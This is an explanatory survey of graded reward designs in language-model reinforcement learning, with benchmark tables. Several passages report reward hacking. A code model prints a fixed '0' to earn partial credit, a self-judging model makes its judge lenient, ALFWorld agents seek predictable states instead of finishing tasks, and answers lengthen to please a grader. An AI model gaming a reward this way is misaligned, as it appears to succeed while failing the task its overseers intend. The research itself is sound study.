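Partial credit for code is the simplest graded reward to test, since the verifier already runs the separate tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with an all-or-nothing reward in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained each model on 3,521 problems for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and kept all other settings the same. The table gives results on 403 new problems, where a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test.

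| Model | Algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, fraction | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit helped the first model learn faster at the start, but it didn't improve any model's final accuracy by more than 0.3 points. It lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons. Using partial credit for the first third of training and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards gave no clear benefit either.

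The reward did carry more detail, since 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed contained at least three distinct scores. To find out why this didn't help, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems where every rollout in the group failed at least one test, so an all-or-nothing reward would produce no update. They applied a small update based on partial credit and measured whether it made a known correct solution more likely. The solution's probability barely changed, because some rollouts pushed it up and others pushed it down.

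One problem is to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force program multiplied enormous integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. A program closer to the correct method scored lower because of a logical error, so partial credit reinforced the brute-force program and discouraged the other. Li and colleagues had a language model classify failed programs as either needing a small repair or taking the wrong approach. In 57.4% of the 392 problems, at least one program with the wrong approach had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage.

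This measurement used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so it could have missed progress towards other correct solutions. But the final scores also show little benefit from the extra updates.

Large numbers of easy tests make the problem worse. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. A program that passes all the easy tests scores 0.9, while a program that passes the hard test and seven easy ones scores only 0.8. Wang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to tests that few programs pass, and by dividing each test's weight by roughly the number of tests with similar pass rates. They also add an all-or-nothing reward for solving the whole problem. They trained Qwen3-8B with up to four attempts per problem, showing it the test results after each one:

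| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval Plus | BigCodeBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 31.6% | 30.5% | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Fraction of tests passed | 29.4% | 29.6% | 91.7% | 43.5% |
| Reweighted tests | 37.6% | 31.1% | 92.3% | 45.2% |
| Reweighted tests and all-or-nothing | 40.4% | 33.1% | 93.1% | 45.7% |

With all-or-nothing rewards, 60–70% of groups had zero advantage, while the full method kept this share below 25% for most of training. Only part of the 8.8-point gain on Codeforces came from partial credit, because the same method without it scored 34.7%, 3.1 points above ordinary GRPO.

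Li and colleagues also gave hard tests more weight but found no gain. Repeated attempts may explain the difference, since a model that sees its test results can use partial progress in the next attempt. When Wang and colleagues allowed only one attempt in training and testing, their average gain over all-or-nothing rewards was 1.3 points.

Partial credit moves the strongest reward signal towards harder problems. Suppose a program passes each of ten tests independently with the same probability. Its score varies most when that probability is 50%, and it then passes all ten tests only 0.1% of the time. When it has a 50% chance of passing all ten, it passes each test 93% of the time, and its score has a quarter of the maximum variance. If the tests always pass or fail together, the peak stays at an overall pass rate of 50%. But measurements on the 392 problems show that a strong signal on hard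 problems can still point in unhelpful directions.

### When a model settles for partial credit

When a reward gives partial credit for reaching an intermediate stage, a model can learn to stop there. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for running without an error but giving the wrong output. The model learned to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It scored lower on new problems than a model trained without partial credit.

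Printing "0" was a sensible strategy on hard problems. Suppose an honest attempt passes 2% of the time, crashes 20% of the time and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer, for a reward of 0.2. Its average reward is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.176, while printing "0" always gets 0.2. The honest attempt has a higher average reward only if its pass rate is more than a quarter of its crash rate. With an all-or-nothing reward, the honest attempt would still have the higher average, but it would rarely produce a signal.

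*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives even more credit for early stages. Its score for whether a program works is 0.2 if the syntax is valid, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on passing tests, so a program that prints a fixed string gets 60% of the maximum.

### Checklists and learned judges

Many tasks have several requirements but no single correct answer. For example, a hotel might want a description of under 100 words that names the nearest station and contains no exclamation marks. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns the requirements in such a prompt into a checklist. A language model judges each item separately, and the reward is the fraction of items the response satisfies.

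Dash and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on prompts with requirements that a program can also check. This let them compare learned judges with exact rules. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and a separate language model judged the responses. The scores are from IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with similar requirements, after 500 training steps:

| Reward | IFEval |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9% |
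| Checklist, 20-billion-parameter judge | 84.2% |
| Checklist, 120-billion-parameter judge | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | 88.9% |

The quality of the judge mattered a great deal. When the judge was a fixed copy of the original model, 200 steps of training produced no improvement. Better checklists also helped. With the smaller judge, accuracy after 200 steps was 75.1% with checklists from the original model, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true requirements.

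Judging items separately can reduce errors. When the smaller judge assessed a whole response at once, it recognised only 47.7% of the correct ones. When it assessed single items, it recognised 87.3% of those that the response satisfied. It correctly rejected 66.2% of faulty responses and 71.7% of unmet items. From these rates we can calculate how far each reward falls, on average, from an exact verdict of 1 for a fully correct response and 0 for any other. The table gives the average squared error for a prompt with three requirements, assuming that the judge's errors are independent:

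| Requirements met | One overall judgement | Average of three judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The checklist is much more accurate for fully correct responses, but it gives too much credit to responses that miss one requirement. Dash and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which more items reduce the judge's random errors but can't remove the bias from rewarding incomplete responses. Their measure is stricter than necessary because it counts errors that raise every reward equally, which a baseline would remove.

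The reward became much less reliable when the model being trained was also the judge. Training could then increase the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of improving the responses. After 400 steps, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, consistent with a judge that had learned to approve almost everything. Training the judge on labelled examples and penalising lenient judgements on failed responses prevented this. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, still well below the results with separate judges.

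*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used a checklist-like reward for research questions, summaries, plans and other writing. One model writes tasks based on documents, and another answers them without seeing the source document. A fixed copy of the original model writes the criteria and grades the answers. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8, compared with 33.4 after training on about 9,000 curated prompts. Without a length penalty, the answers kept getting longer because the grader tended to give longer answers higher scores.

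*SCOPE* rewards the task writer most when the answers' average score is 0.5, and keeps tasks with averages between 0.2 and 0.8. Kwan and colleagues justify this with the formula for the variance of a pass/fail reward, but for graded scores that formula gives only an upper limit on the variance (the Bhatia–Davis inequality). If eight answers each meet two of four criteria, their average is 0.5 but all their advantages are zero. With rubric scores, the spread within a group is therefore a better guide to useful difficulty than the average. Progress stalled after the first round when the task writer stopped learning. This suggests that tasks need to become harder as the model improves, but it isn't evidence that 0.5 is the best target.

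### Rewards for individual steps

A pass/fail reward gives every step in a rollout the same advantage. A step-level reward can instead measure how much each step changes the chance of passing. If V(h) is the chance of passing after the model has written h, the reward for a step that extends h to h′ is V(h′) − V(h).

Suppose a problem has a 50% pass rate. A good first step raises the chance of passing to 75%, a mistake in the second step lowers it to 25%, and the third step gives a wrong answer. The steps earn +0.25, −0.50 and −0.25. These add up to −0.50, the final reward of 0 minus the original 50% chance, but the good first step gets positive credit even though the answer is wrong. V, the chance of passing from a given point, is hard to estimate. With eight continuations from each point, the standard error is about 18 percentage points when the true chance is 50%, compared with the first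 step's credit of 25 points.

SCOPE-RL, a method from Liu and colleagues that is unrelated to *SCOPE*, avoids these estimates by checking sub-questions. When fewer than half of a group's eight rollouts pass, the model retries the problem with sub-questions that lead up to it. Half of the reward is for the sub-questions and half is for the final answer. A sub-question counts only if all the earlier ones are correct, so the model can't earn credit by guessing the later ones. With four sub-questions, answering the first three correctly earns 0.375, while missing the first earns 0 even if the rest are right.

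In a second stage, SCOPE-RL returns to the original problems and uses a language model to judge the steps of correct solutions. Useful steps raise the reward, and repeated or mistaken steps lower it. Wrong answers always get 0, so a neat but incorrect solution earns nothing. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on four mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy, DAPO's problems | Tokens, DAPO's problems | Accuracy, Big-Math | Tokens, Big-Math |
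|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.8% | 6,936 | 53.6% | 8,228 |
| Sub-questions only | 65.9% | 6,948 | 62.4% | 6,245 |
| Both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 | 64.8% | 5,994 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the sub-questions, and the second stage mainly shortened the solutions. The sub-questions give a signal on problems the model usually fails, while the judge's scores give one on problems it usually solves. However, the sub-questions and their answers also supply information that GRPO didn't have, and each hard problem needs a second group of rollouts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the graded reward itself.

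Step-level rewards can also fail badly. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points. At each step, the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These prediction rewards could total at most 0.1 over a whole attempt.

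Even so, every run that kept this reward with GRPO's usual division failed to learn the tasks. In ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to nearly zero, because they had learned to stay in predictable situations instead of completing tasks. When every attempt in a group failed, the rewards differed mostly because of the prediction reward, and the division enlarged those differences. Success still ended at 0% or 1% when the prediction reward's weight was reduced from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01. Removing only the division restored the success rate to about what it was without the prediction reward.

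The software strengthened the effect by calculating the standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 200, instead of over four attempts. A single advantage can reach about 14 among 200 values but only 1.5 among four. The danger was greatest on hard tasks, where all-fail groups are common, whereas a length term has its strongest effect on easy tasks.

Wang also tested Thinking Machines' idea that predicting the environment could teach a model more than the pass/fail verdict does. Wang used a separate training loss to teach the agent to reproduce the real observations, rather than rewarding good predictions. This did no harm on a four-billion-parameter model, but training on shuffled or random text produced higher success rates in both comparisons (78.8% against 68.6%, and 67.9% against 57.9%). Any benefit must therefore have come from something other than the content of the observations.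 Wang is a lone independent researcher who registered the study's predictions in advance, and some of the comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

### Rewards for every token

On-policy distillation goes further and gives a separate reward for every token. The model being trained, the student, writes a rollout. A stronger model, the teacher, then calculates the probability with which it would have written each token. The reward for a token is

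log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

The average of this reward is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it is highest when the two agree.

In the earlier example, the model chose between three next steps with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the last was correct. If the teacher gives these steps probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, their rewards are −1.79, −1.10 and +2.08. On average, training lowers the logit of the first step, raises that of the correct step by almost as much, and hardly changes the second. By contrast, penalizing the first step after a failed rollout raised the logit of the other wrong step most.

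A reward based on what a teacher model would have written doesn't depend on whether the student's answer passes, so it gives a signal at any pass rate, including 0% and 100%. The best prompts are those where the teacher and student disagree and the teacher is right. The signal carries many bits, but some of them reflect the teacher's choice of wording and its mistakes.

More feedback per rollout also doesn't guarantee faster learning. In Gernitis's small experiment, models did worse on MATH with a reward on every token than with one reward per rollout. In *Distill Where You Fail*, the teacher's grades gave little guidance on prompts where every answer failed.
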